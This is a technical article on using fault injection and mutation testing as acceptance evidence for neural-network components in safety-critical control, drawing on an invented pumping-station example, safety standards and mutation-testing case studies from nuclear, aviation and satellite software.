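# Fault injection and mutation testing as acceptance evidence for learned components in safety-critical control

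## What has to be shown, and what each method measures

Fault injection and mutation testing both test a system by deliberately putting faults into it. In fault injection, engineers disturb the hardware, inputs or software and check whether the system stays safe. In mutation testing, they make many slightly faulty versions of a program, called mutants, and count how many the existing tests can distinguish from the original. Both methods were developed for conventional hardware and hand-written software. A learned component is a part of the software whose behaviour is learned from data or by trial and error instead of being written as rules. Engineers who put one into safety-related control software have to convince an assessor independent of the developers that it is fit for use.

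### A pump, a neural network and a trip

Water supply already offers examples. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) proposes using machine learning to choose when pumps run, which can save energy and reduce carbon emissions. The paper warns that learned advice can be arbitrarily bad, and that a controller that lets the water level fall too low can cause a serious accident if a fire breaks out. It therefore ties the learned controller to a trusted conventional one, so that safety is no worse than under the conventional controller. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems Using Probabilistic Water Demand* (2026) also places a conventional fall-back policy behind its controller, in place of the human operators who would step in at critical conditions. That fall-back has perfect foresight of water demand, which suits a benchmark in simulation,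 but a protective device in a real pumping station must rely on its sensors alone.

In a simpler, invented case, a pump fills a tank 5 metres deep that supplies a town and its fire hydrants. Once a minute, a small neural network sets the pump speed based on the water level, a forecast of demand and the price of electricity. A trip, made up of a level switch and a relay, cuts the power when the water reaches 4.5 metres, whatever speed the network has set. The trip is a monitor, meaning a simpler, conventional component that checks the learned component and overrides it when its output is unsafe. It protects only against overflow, so there is no backup if the network lets the tank run dry.

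An assessor can follow the trip's wiring diagram by eye, but nobody can read several thousand trained weights that way, so the case for the network has to rest largely on measurements. Standards are another reason to measure. IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. The *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022) divides every safety function into what it must do and how reliably it must do it. In the overview's example, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and this function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150. The standard expresses the required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each level sets a numerical limit on how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

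A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, such as "stop the pump at 4.5 metres", and not to a neural network by itself. But if the designers rely on the network to keep water in the tank for the fire hydrants, keeping it there is also a safety function, and the network has to meet the target for that function.

### Faults, failures and oracles

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect in the system, an error is a wrong internal state that may or may not affect the system's external behaviour, and a failure is the moment the system departs from its required behaviour. Suppose the contacts of the trip's relay have welded together. The fault lies dormant while the water stays low. When the level reaches 4.5 metres, the relay stays closed (the error),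 the pump keeps running, and the tank overflows (the failure). The taxonomy also counts it as a failure when a system complies with an inadequate specification.

The welded relay is a random hardware fault, caused by wear. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification or design, which, as the ILO Encyclopaedia explains, can cause a failure when a particular combination of inputs occurs. Engineers can count failures among thousands of identical relays to obtain a failure rate. A systematic fault has no such rate, because it causes the same failure every time the triggering situation arises, so the frequency of failure depends on how often that situation arises.

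Systematic faults are also common. IEC reproduces the British Health and Safety Executive's count of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of them and in design and implementation in another 15%. The sample is small and covers only systems that had already gone wrong, but it is a reason to examine the requirements closely before examining the hardware.

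The failures of a neural network with fixed weights are mostly systematic, because the network sets the same speed whenever it receives the same inputs. If it responds dangerously to a low tank combined with a very high electricity price, it will do so each time the two coincide. The processor it runs on can still fail at random.

An oracle is whatever decides whether an observed test result is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a function that maps a sequence of stimuli and observations to true or false. The function may be partial, giving no verdict on some sequences. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

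For the pump, an obvious oracle is "the level stays between 1 and 4.5 metres". If every correct run meets this condition, the oracle is complete. It is not sound, because it also accepts a run in which the network switches the pump on and off every minute until the motor wears out. More tests would not fix this, so someone has to write a requirement about switching.

### Three questions

The assessor of the pumping station needs answers to three separate questions, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

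1. Would the tests expose a bad component? Mutation testing addresses this, and its result describes the tests.
2. Does the system stay safe when something fails? Fault injection addresses this, and its result describes the protection around the fault.
3. How often will the component fail dangerously in use? Neither method can answer this alone.

### Mutation testing on three lines of code

This invented program limits the pump to 100% of its rated speed:

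```
if speed > 100:
    speed = 100
return speed
```

It has two tests. An input of 60 should return 60, and an input of 130 should return 100. Both pass.

A tool makes mutants by applying mutation operators, which are rules for changing the program. One common operator replaces a comparison sign. If `>` becomes `<`, an input of 60 returns 100, so the first test fails and the tests have killed the mutant. If `>` becomes `>=`, the program now also replaces an input of exactly 100 with 100, which leaves the output unchanged. This is called an equivalent mutant, and no test can kill it because it behaves exactly like the original.

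Another operator alters constants. If it changes the first line to compare the speed with 110, both tests still pass, although the mutant would let a speed of 105 through. The mutant survives because neither test uses a value just above the limit. A third test with an input of 105 kills it.

The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests kill. Here the third test raised it from one out of two (50%) to two out of two (100%), although the program did not change. A wrong requirement would not lower the score either. If the manufacturer of the pump allows only 90% of rated speed, the program and the tests are wrong in the same way, and the score is still 100%.

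The method relies on two assumptions to draw conclusions about real faults from success against artificial ones. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) calls one of them the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one. Suppose a program passes all its tests, and the tests distinguish it from every nearby program that behaves differently. By the hypothesis, the program or one of its neighbours is correct. A correct neighbour would also pass all the tests, so the tests could not distinguish it from the original program. The two must therefore behave identically, which means the original program is also correct.

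There are far too many nearby programs to run them all, so mutation testing relies on a second assumption, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) named the coupling effect in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. The assumption is that, in many cases, tests that uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones. If it holds, engineers need only make mutants with a single small change.

Budd and colleagues proved a version of this for decision tables, simple programs that match a list of yes/no conditions against rules. Such a table has at most two mutants per entry, whereas the number of possible inputs doubles with every added condition, so killing every mutant can take far fewer tests than trying every input. Their proof requires each rule to lead to a distinct set of actions. They show that the result can fail without this requirement, using one table that depends only on conditions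 1 and 3 and another that depends only on conditions 2 and 4. Eight tests kill every mutant of the first table, yet the two tables give the same answer on all eight. Similarly, a program for the pumping station could read entirely the wrong sensors and still pass a set of tests with a perfect mutation score. For ordinary software, both assumptions are claims about how people make mistakes, and the evidence on them is mixed.

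### Fault injection on a stuck sensor

Avižienis and colleagues describe fault injection as testing in which faults or errors are part of the test pattern, and they class it as a way of verifying that a system tolerates faults. In the invented pumping station, a test engineer freezes the level reading at 3.0 metres while the true level rises by 2 centimetres a minute. The network keeps receiving 3.0, so the pump keeps filling the tank. After 75 minutes the water reaches 4.5 metres. If the trip has its own level switch, it cuts the power at that point, 25 minutes before the tank would overflow. If the designers connected the trip to the same sensor as the network, the trip also receives 3.0 and the tank overflows.

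The engineer then freezes the reading at 4.0 metres while the tank drains. The network keeps the pump slow because the reading indicates a well-filled tank, the high-level trip has no high level to respond to, and the tank runs dry. The two experiments reveal a shared sensor and a missing low-level trip, and neither requires a defect in the network.

Repeated over many faults, the experiment gives a proportion. Avižienis and colleagues call it coverage, the conditional probability that the protection works, given that a fault has occurred. To get from there to a frequency, the engineer needs a second number:

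rate of dangerous failures = rate of faults × (1 − coverage)

In another invented example, the level sensor sticks once in ten years and the system stays safe in 95 of 100 injected cases, which gives one dangerous failure in 200 years. Fault injection provides only the 95%, and the sticking rate comes from another source, perhaps the maintenance records. The estimate also depends on the injected faults resembling the real ones. A system that copes well with a frozen sensor may not stay safe when the sensor drifts slowly.

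There are no maintenance records for a dangerous behavior encoded in the network's weights. Operational testing, in which the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in use, could supply a failure rate. Avižienis and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of testing, in which the main concern is whether the inputs are representative.

Mutation testing and fault injection can begin with the same edit. An engineer who changes the limiter's 100 to 110 has made a mutant if the aim is to find out whether the tests catch it, and has injected a fault if the aim is to find out whether the trip copes with it. If a non-equivalent mutant has no visible effect, the tests have a weakness, whereas an injected fault with no visible effect can be evidence that the system tolerates the fault, provided that the fault was active and the engineer measured the right thing.

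### Where a learned component strains both methods

Nothing in the neural network corresponds to the line with the 100 in it. The network's behaviour is spread over thousands of weights, and a small change to one of them may have no measurable effect. No programmer wrote those weights, so the competent programmer hypothesis does not obviously apply. People did choose the training data, the size of the network and the length of training, and they may have chosen badly. A mutation operator for a learned component can therefore change those choices instead, for example by deleting a tenth of the training data. It is unclear whether the resulting network is "close" to the original in the sense the 1980 argument requires.

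The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses "mutation tests" in a different sense. The tests it recommends change the background of an image, or some other irrelevant input, to find out whether a network relies on accidental cues. They leave the component unchanged and yield no mutation score.

Deleting training data also means retraining, which changes the network even if the data stay the same. The starting weights and the order of the examples usually depend on a random seed, and each seed produces a trained instance with somewhat different behaviour. If three of ten instances trained on the full data fail a test, one failure by an instance trained on the reduced data is hardly evidence that the deletion had an effect. Deciding whether a mutant is "killed" therefore requires a statistical comparison of two groups of trained instances, whereas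 for the speed limiter it only required comparing two programs. The assessor, however, has to approve the particular instance that will run the pump.

Learned components also have significant error rates, according to the National Academies, partly because sensors give an incomplete picture and partly because learning is statistical. If the speed limiter returns 101 even once, it has a bug, but a network that sets a poor speed in one minute out of a thousand may be as good as training can make it. A single failed test is therefore not enough to reject the network, and the engineer needs an acceptance criterion, a measurable condition that everyone agrees on before testing starts.

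Fault injection needs an undisturbed baseline for the same reason. If the tank falls below 1 metre in two of 100 runs with no fault, three such runs out of 100 with a stuck sensor are very little evidence that the stuck sensor has an effect. The National Academies also warn that controllers trained by trial and error can be highly effective and still become unstable. In a control loop, each speed affects the next water level, so errors that look harmless one at a time can build up, and a test of single outputs may miss this.

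Incomplete requirements are probably the hardest of these difficulties. For a learned component, the training data largely take the place of a written specification. Nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, and the National Academies conclude that such a specification will always be incomplete. In the pumping station, the data may include no night when the tank was nearly full, electricity was almost free and the fire brigade was drawing water at the maximum rate, and the written requirements may not cover such a night either. A mutant that differs from the original only on such a night will survive if the tests leave that case out. If the tests include it, they may kill the mutant for a difference that nobody can show to be wrong. If an injected fault brings the system into that situation, the engineer will have a complete recording of the run but no agreed way to judge whether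 the system behaved correctly.

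## What safety standards ask for in numbers

Safety standards set exact limits on how often a complete safety function may fail, and there is an accepted way to use fault injection in the calculation for its hardware. For software, they mostly list development and test methods and don't require a mutation score. The newer documents on AI leave most acceptance criteria to the company seeking approval.

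### Failure rates for the whole safety function

IEC 61508 states its limits in two forms. If a function has to act no more than once a year, the limit applies to the average probability that it fails dangerously when needed. If it has to act more often, or continuously, the limit applies to dangerous failures per hour. These are the bands in the 2010 edition:

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
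|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The valve in IEC's overview has to reduce risk by a factor of 150, so it may fail on at most one demand in 150, or 0.0067, which is in the band for SIL 2. In the invented pumping station, the trip should rarely have to act, so the low-demand column applies. The neural network sets the pump speed every minute, so keeping water in the tank for the hydrants is a continuous function. Even SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for such a function. If the network set a poor speed in one minute out of a thousand and every poor speed were dangerous, its failure rate would be 6,000 times that limit. Most poor speeds do no harm because the tank evens them out, but the designers would need evidence for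 that.

The standard also bars designers from claiming a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system that performs no safety function. They must support whatever rate they do claim with operating experience, a reliability analysis or industry data. An applicant can therefore claim modest reliability for the network and rely on separate protection for the rest of the risk reduction. In the pumping station this would require a low-level trip, which the design still lacks.

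### Where fault injection enters the hardware calculation

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a safety mechanism detects, weighted by how often they occur. IEC 61508 grades coverage as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. The standard recommends fault injection, which it calls fault insertion, most strongly when the claimed coverage is at least 90%.

Suppose the trip's level switch and relay fail dangerously at a combined rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and technicians test the trip once a year, or every 8,760 hours (all invented figures). A fault that arises at a random time stays hidden for half a year on average, so, roughly:

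average probability of failure on demand = failure rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage) × test interval / 2

Without diagnostics the result is 0.0088, in the band for SIL 2. If an automatic self-test detects 90% of the dangerous failures and stops the pump, the result falls to 0.00088, in the band for SIL 3. Because the 90% figure raises the trip by a whole level, the assessor will want to know where it came from. The calculation alone is not enough to claim SIL 3. The standard also limits the claim according to the amount of redundancy and the share of failures that are either safe or detected, and the designers must control systematic faults.

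ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. It has three hardware measures:

- The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that cannot violate a safety goal through one fault alone, either because the fault is harmless or because a safety mechanism controls it.
- The latent-fault metric is the share of the remaining failure rate that does not stay hidden until a second fault makes it dangerous. The welded relay in the trip is a latent fault, because nobody notices it until the network also overfills the tank.
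- The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures is the rate at which such failures violate the safety goal, per hour of operation.

| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Random hardware failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 10⁻⁷ |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10⁻⁸ |

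These values are from the 2018 edition. They are recommendations for ASIL B, and ASIL A has no values. An applicant should confirm the figures in both tables against the edition that the contract or regulator specifies.

In another invented example, a control unit has 1,000 failures per billion hours, 600 of them in the processor. The designers assume that a safety mechanism covers 99% of the processor's failures, which leaves 6 uncovered, and other parts contribute 2 more. The single-point fault metric is 1 − 8/1,000, or 99.2%, which meets the target for ASIL D. A fault injection campaign then shows that the mechanism covers only 95%. That leaves 30 processor failures uncovered, so the metric drops to 96.8% and the unit misses even the target for ASIL C.

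All of these figures concern random hardware faults. A badly trained network on a perfect processor would not change any of them.

### Software: methods instead of failure rates

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, has tables that grade each technique for each SIL, from "not recommended" to "highly recommended". The applicant has to use a suitable combination of techniques or justify leaving something out, but does not have to prove a failure rate for the software. DO-178C, the software standard for aircraft, states that developing software to one of its levels does not give that software a failure rate.

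The tables include percentages for structural coverage, the share of the program's structure that the tests exercise. They list 100% coverage of entry points, statements and branches, as well as 100% modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. They recommend the more demanding kinds more strongly at higher SILs.

Tests can achieve 100% on all four measures and still miss faults. For the three-line speed limiter from the previous section, the first two tests, with inputs of 60 and 130, reach 100% on each measure but miss the mutant that compares the speed with 110, and their mutation score is only 50%.

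IEC 61508 includes a close relative of mutation testing called error seeding. Engineers insert known types of mistake into a program and run the existing tests. If the tests find only some of these mistakes, the tests are inadequate. The standard also describes how to use the share found to estimate the number of real errors remaining. Suppose the tests find 16 of 20 seeded errors and 8 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, there were about 10 real errors, and about 2 remain. The standard warns that tests may find every seeded error simply because the errors were too easy. It recommends the technique at higher SILs but does not set a minimum share of seeded errors that the tests must find. ISO 26262 lists fault injection among its methods for testing software, also without a pass mark.

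### Deriving acceptance criteria for a learned component

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a means of correcting faults, and advises against that use above SIL 1. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI more fully, but as a technical report it describes methods without imposing requirements. BSI, the British standards body, still listed it as current in August 2026. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text under the title *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

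The report classifies an application by what the AI does in the system and by how far existing standards can deal with the technology. On the first scale, the pump's network would have two usage levels. For the hydrants it would be A1, the most critical level, because it makes automated decisions within a safety function. For overflow it would be C, because it only affects how often the trip has to act.

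The second scale has three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I, which can include the C++ libraries that run a network. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III.

For technology that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from data and human knowledge, and processing inputs to generate outputs. For each stage the applicant:

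1. defines desirable properties, such as robustness;
2. breaks them down into topics and finds methods that address them;
3. sets acceptance criteria for those methods, possibly including thresholds;
4. shows in an overall argument that the criteria fit a general principle of acceptable risk.

The ALARP principle requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. The GAMAB principle, known by its French abbreviation, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

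For the pump, an invented third-stage criterion could be: "With the level sensor stuck, the tank stays above 1 metre in at least 990 of 1,000 simulated runs." The procedure gives the form of the criterion, but the applicant has to supply the 990. If the sensor sticks once in ten years and 1% of those cases are dangerous, this fault causes one dangerous failure in 1,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is about a tenth of the SIL 2 limit, and all other causes of an empty tank combined must fit within the rest.

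The worked examples in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition also leave the required values open. For a warehouse robot that uses a neural network to decide when to stop, they call for performance measures for pixels, images and sequences, and for stopping criteria that the developers fix before testing, but they give no values for either. An automotive example does specify that a third person should label 10% of the images, but that figure concerns data quality.

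TR 5469 encourages fault injection in simulation, where engineers can introduce faults at many points and in combinations that would be impractical in a real system. It also mentions altering individual weights to represent faults in the underlying hardware. It describes the fraction of failures that lead to safe behaviour as useful for certain types of network, but sets no minimum. This fraction is close to the hardware calculation, although it only covers damage to a trained network and not bad training.

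Mutation testing has weaker support. TR 5469 describes error seeding as applicable to AI, but does so in an annex about Class I elements. This supports seeding errors in the software that runs the pump's network, but hardly supports mutating the network itself. The same annex notes that deep neural networks typically have no branching statements, so full branch coverage would be easy to achieve and reveal very little.

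TR 5469 goes further than the software part of IEC 61508 by setting acceptable failure rates for an AI function when proof is impossible. It derives these rates from the goals for the whole system, and bases the number of tests on the rates and the desired confidence. The target can therefore be a number, but the applicant must justify it.

A three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will follow TR 5469. Part 1 contains requirements for use with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. The third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* contains examples, and it was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. An applicant who cites a draft should record its date, because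 the requirements can still change.

### Acceptance criteria and validation targets for road vehicles

A car with no broken parts can still be dangerous, for example if its camera software misses a pedestrian in unusual light. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards of this kind. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains that the standard requires a quantitative acceptance criterion and related validation targets for each safety goal. The developer must choose and defend both the criterion, which defines how safe the system must be, and the targets, which are measurable values used to argue that the system meets the criterion.

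Burton expresses the criterion as a conditional probability:

P(output meets its guarantee | assumptions about the operating domain hold) ≥ acceptance criterion

The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. The probability weights each input by how often it occurs there, so a test set with a different mix of inputs can give a misleading failure rate. Suppose the pump's network fails on 50 of 500 simulated nights with a major fire and on none of 500 ordinary nights (invented figures). The measured failure rate is 5%, but if major fires occur on one night in a thousand, the rate in use is 0.01%. Testing only ordinary nights would have given a rate of zero. Burton points out that nobody can know the distribution of inputs perfectly for a complex system such as automated driving, so any measured rate is an approximation.

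Burton also argues that tests must represent the operating domain and be able to detect failures. A mutation score could help show that the tests detect failures, but not that they represent the domain. If the safety goal depends on a monitor catching the network's errors, the result of a fault injection campaign could itself serve as a validation target.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, deals specifically with AI in series-production vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard. Its framework runs from safety requirements and data quality to testing and the final safety argument, according to a summary of the draft. The draft has a clause on metrics and the design of thresholds, which an applicant should read before proposing a pass mark.

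A successor is at an early stage. ISO (2026) lists proposals, dated 10 February, for separate parts on definitions and general requirements. ISO has since registered the general requirements as a new project, ISO 8800-2, and intends later parts to refine them for specific methods such as machine learning.

### Aviation and nuclear power

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants for quantified bounds on how much worse a model may perform on new data, but does not prescribe their size. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), which opened the draft for comments on 1 August 2025, describes it as a process standard, so it will probably focus more on how to develop a learned component than on a permitted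 failure rate. In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but the working group's page at EUROCAE lists 31 December 2026.

Nuclear regulators are more sceptical about numbers. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (September 2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission write that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They add that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance of safety. They also state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

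An applicant can set a failure-rate target for the learned component itself under TR 5469, but may be unable to convince a nuclear assessor that any test result shows the component meets it. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggest that the integrity may have to come from the architecture instead. Conventional systems could restrict the AI's inputs and outputs, and an independent, sufficiently reliable system could deal with its failures.

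In the pumping station, the numerical claim would then rest on a high-level trip and a low-level trip, whose hardware has failure rates and diagnostic coverage that an assessor can check. The designers would still have to show that each trip acts early enough at any pump speed the network sets, and that cutting the power is the right response. Cutting the power is right when the tank is about to overflow, but it would make matters worse when the tank is nearly empty during a fire.

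## Mutation testing of conventional control code

Mutation testing is easiest on short, deterministic programs that an engineer can read line by line. Much conventional control code is like this. Researchers have tried the method on software for nuclear plants, aircraft and satellites, and their results provide a baseline for judging what it could achieve on a learned component.

### The procedure

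1. Engineers choose the mutation operators.
2. A tool applies each operator wherever it fits in the code, making one mutant per change.
3. The tool runs the tests on every mutant. One failed test is enough to kill a mutant, provided that the original program passes the same test.
4. The engineers discard invalid mutants, which do not compile, as well as equivalent mutants and duplicates, which behave exactly like another mutant.
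5. They divide the number of killed mutants by the number that remain, which gives the mutation score.
6. They write new tests to kill the survivors and repeat the process.

The fourth step used to require a lot of manual work, because no algorithm can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent. Trivial compiler equivalence automates part of this work. It relies on the compiler, which can simplify a program while translating source code into machine instructions. If a mutant compiles to the same machine code as the original, the two behave identically and the mutant is equivalent. If two mutants compile to the same machine code, one of them is a duplicate. For the speed limiter, an optimising compiler may produce the same instructions for `speed > 100` and its equivalent mutant `speed >= 100`. The technique misses equivalent mutants whose machine code differs, so someone still has to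 inspect the mutants that the tests fail to kill.

### How equivalent mutants move the score

Delgado-Pérez, Habli and Gregory (2018), in *Evaluation of Mutation Testing in a Nuclear Industry Case Study*, applied the procedure to a device that the UK nuclear industry uses in a range of safety applications. The device reads sensors, performs user-configurable calculations, and produces safety outputs. The supplier had developed it to SIL 3, and its tests covered every branch of the code. The study used 15 C functions, each 10 to 63 lines long, with 302 tests in total. Nine of the 11 chosen mutation operators produced mutants.

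The first run gave a score of 82%, and the final score was 92%. The published counts show where the difference came from:

| Mutants included | Killed | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generated mutants | 2,056 | 2,509 | 81.9% |
| After removing 88 invalid mutants | 1,968 | 2,421 | 81.3% |
| After removing 208 that the compiler showed to be equivalent | 1,968 | 2,213 | 88.9% |
| After removing 806 duplicates | 1,253 | 1,407 | 89.1% |
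| After removing 48 that people judged equivalent | 1,253 | 1,359 | 92.2% |

The tool had counted the invalid mutants as killed, which slightly inflated the first score. Equivalent mutants lowered it by much more, because no test could kill them. Removing the duplicates barely changed the score but left fewer mutants to run and inspect. In total, the compiler reduced the number of live mutants needing inspection from 453 to 154.

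The compiler comparison also wrongly marked six mutants in one function as equivalent, although the existing tests had killed them. The error disappeared when the researchers compiled that function without optimisation, but they did not find the cause. A killed mutant cannot be equivalent, so engineers can catch such errors by checking the mutants marked equivalent against the test results.

Some tools also automate the final inspection, which makes the score harder to trust. *Applicability of Mutation Testing to Flight Software* (Pastore, Cornejo and Viganò, 2021) describes one such tool, MASS, which they developed in the European Space Agency's FAQAS project. MASS records which code each test executes. If a live mutant has the same coverage as the original program in every test, MASS labels it "likely equivalent" and excludes it from the score.

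For a library of mathematical functions used in flight software, MASS ran a random sample of 461 mutants. The tests killed 369 of them, and the tool classed 53 of the 92 survivors as likely equivalent. The reported score is therefore 369/(461 − 53), or 90.4%. If none of the 53 is equivalent, the score is 369/461, or 80.0%.

The shortcut can give a wrong result for the speed limiter. With inputs of 60 and 130, the mutant that compares the speed with 110 executes the same lines as the original, so the tool would count it as likely equivalent, although an input of 105 kills it. The score for those two tests would then be 100% instead of 50%. An assessor should therefore ask for the counts behind a score and the method used to identify equivalent mutants.

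### What the surviving mutants revealed

In the nuclear study, 106 mutants survived although the tests covered every branch. Three functions accounted for 80 of the survivors, while in four others the tests killed every non-equivalent mutant. The worst function had a mutation score of only 63.6%. GomSpace, a satellite manufacturer that took part in FAQAS, suggested requiring a minimum score before a test suite can pass to the next stage. The nuclear device's tests would meet a 90% minimum overall despite the worst function, so it makes sense to set the minimum for each function separately.

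Altered constants and comparison signs produced 83 of the 106 survivors. Delgado-Pérez and colleagues examined them and found that the tests did not fully check boundary values in all functions. The tests for the speed limiter have the same weakness, since they lack an input of 105.

More demanding coverage does not remove the problem. Baker and Habli (2013), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Testing for Improving the Test Quality*, examined two airborne systems whose tests had already met the coverage requirements for certification and passed a manual review. One was written in C and the other in Ada. In the C system, whose tests had achieved statement coverage, five kinds of change left survivors:

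- deleting a statement;
- altering a constant;
- replacing a comparison sign;
- replacing an arithmetic operator;
- replacing "and" with "or", or the reverse.

The same five kinds of mutation left survivors in the nuclear device. In the Ada system, where the tests had achieved modified condition/decision coverage, altered constants, comparison signs and arithmetic operators still left survivors. The stricter coverage may explain why the other two kinds left none, but the systems also differed in language and purpose. The flight mathematics library's tests also achieved modified condition/decision coverage and still missed at least some of the 92 live mutants.

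A surviving mutant can also reveal a weak oracle. GomSpace and LuxSpace, the other satellite company in FAQAS, inspected a selection of the live mutants from their own software. They attributed 57% to missing inputs, often for exceptional situations, and 23% to missing oracles. In the missing-oracle cases, a test ran the relevant scenario but did not check the result that the mutant had changed. Most coverage measures would count such a test the same as one that checked the result.

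The companies also found one real fault when an engineer wrote a test to kill a surviving mutant and the original program gave a wrong result. In the nuclear study, the new tests revealed no coding errors. The device had already gone through other assurance, including statistical testing, so the weak tests did not alarm its engineers.

### Mutating the data between components

Single-line code changes poorly imitate faults in how components work together. For example, a sensor may send temperatures in kelvin while the controller expects degrees Celsius. Engineers may also have no source code for a purchased sensor, or may use a simulator in its place during testing.

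*Data-driven Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Viganò, Cornejo and colleagues, 2022) therefore mutates the messages between components instead of the code. Its technique, DaMAT, was also part of FAQAS. Engineers describe each type of message in a table and choose operators for its data items. One operator adds a constant, such as 273.15 to convert degrees Celsius to kelvin. Another replaces a value with one outside its permitted range, and a third keeps repeating an old value.

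The third mutation operator imitates a stuck sensor like the one in the pumping station, but here the aim is to check whether the tests detect the fault.

The researchers applied DaMAT to three subsystems of ESAIL, a maritime microsatellite, and to a library that manages settings on smaller satellites. A mutation can take effect only if a test sends the right type of message with a suitable value, so there are two ways to calculate the score:

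| Software | Planned mutations | Took effect | Killed | Killed, of those that took effect | Killed, of all planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 172 | 100 | 45 | 45.0% | 26.2% |
| GPS | 23 | 22 | 21 | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| Payload data | 29 | 24 | 24 | 100% | 82.8% |
| Settings library | 44 | 41 | 37 | 90.2% | 84.1% |

The last column corresponds to the usual mutation score, which counts a mutant that the tests never trigger as a survivor. Viganò and colleagues use the other calculation, which measures how well the tests check the data they exercise. It gives the payload subsystem a perfect score, although five planned mutations never took effect because the tests lacked the necessary values. The researchers therefore report message and value coverage separately.

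The attitude control subsystem, which controls the satellite's orientation, had the weakest tests. Of its 172 planned mutations, 37 concerned a type of message that no test used, and another 35 needed values that did not occur. The remaining 55 undetected mutations took effect, but the oracles did not detect them. To kill them, the tests would have to check more log entries in 39 cases, more internal variables in 14 and the content of error messages in two.

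None of the live mutants was equivalent, because each changed an output that a test could have checked. This depends on careful preparation, since a badly chosen operator can still create a mutation with no effect. The mutations revealed no new faults, but the satellites were already in orbit and their software had passed every stage of testing.

### Cost

In the nuclear study, it took only 54 new tests to kill the 106 surviving mutants, mostly because one test often killed several. The researchers wrote the new tests by copying existing ones and changing the inputs. This increased the number of tests by 18%, from 302 to 356.

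The percentage increase in tests depends on the starting point. Only 84 of the original tests were needed to kill every mutant the full set killed, and 111 well-chosen tests could kill every non-equivalent mutant, an increase of 32%. Delgado-Pérez and colleagues consider 18% the better estimate because the original tests also served other purposes, such as checking requirements. Both figures are calculated as if every test took the same effort, and neither includes the time people spent inspecting live mutants.

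For large systems, computing time is a bigger obstacle. Running the tests on every code mutant of ESAIL could take up to 589,000 hours, according to Viganò and colleagues. A random sample reduces this to about 1,800 hours. Sampling can estimate the mutation score accurately, but it cannot show that the tests kill every mutant, and it leaves some weaknesses in the tests undiscovered.

Mutating data produces far fewer mutants than mutating code. The settings library had 44 data mutants and 3,931 code mutants. Attitude control took the most time, with about 20 hours of preparation and 947 hours of computation, though 100 computers could complete the computation in roughly nine hours.

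LuxSpace estimated that the FAQAS tools pay for themselves if at least 6% of the problems they report are major. It judged 57% of the 102 problems from data mutation to be major. The company was a partner in the project, so an independent user might rate fewer problems as major, but 57% is well above the 6% threshold.

### What a perfect score establishes

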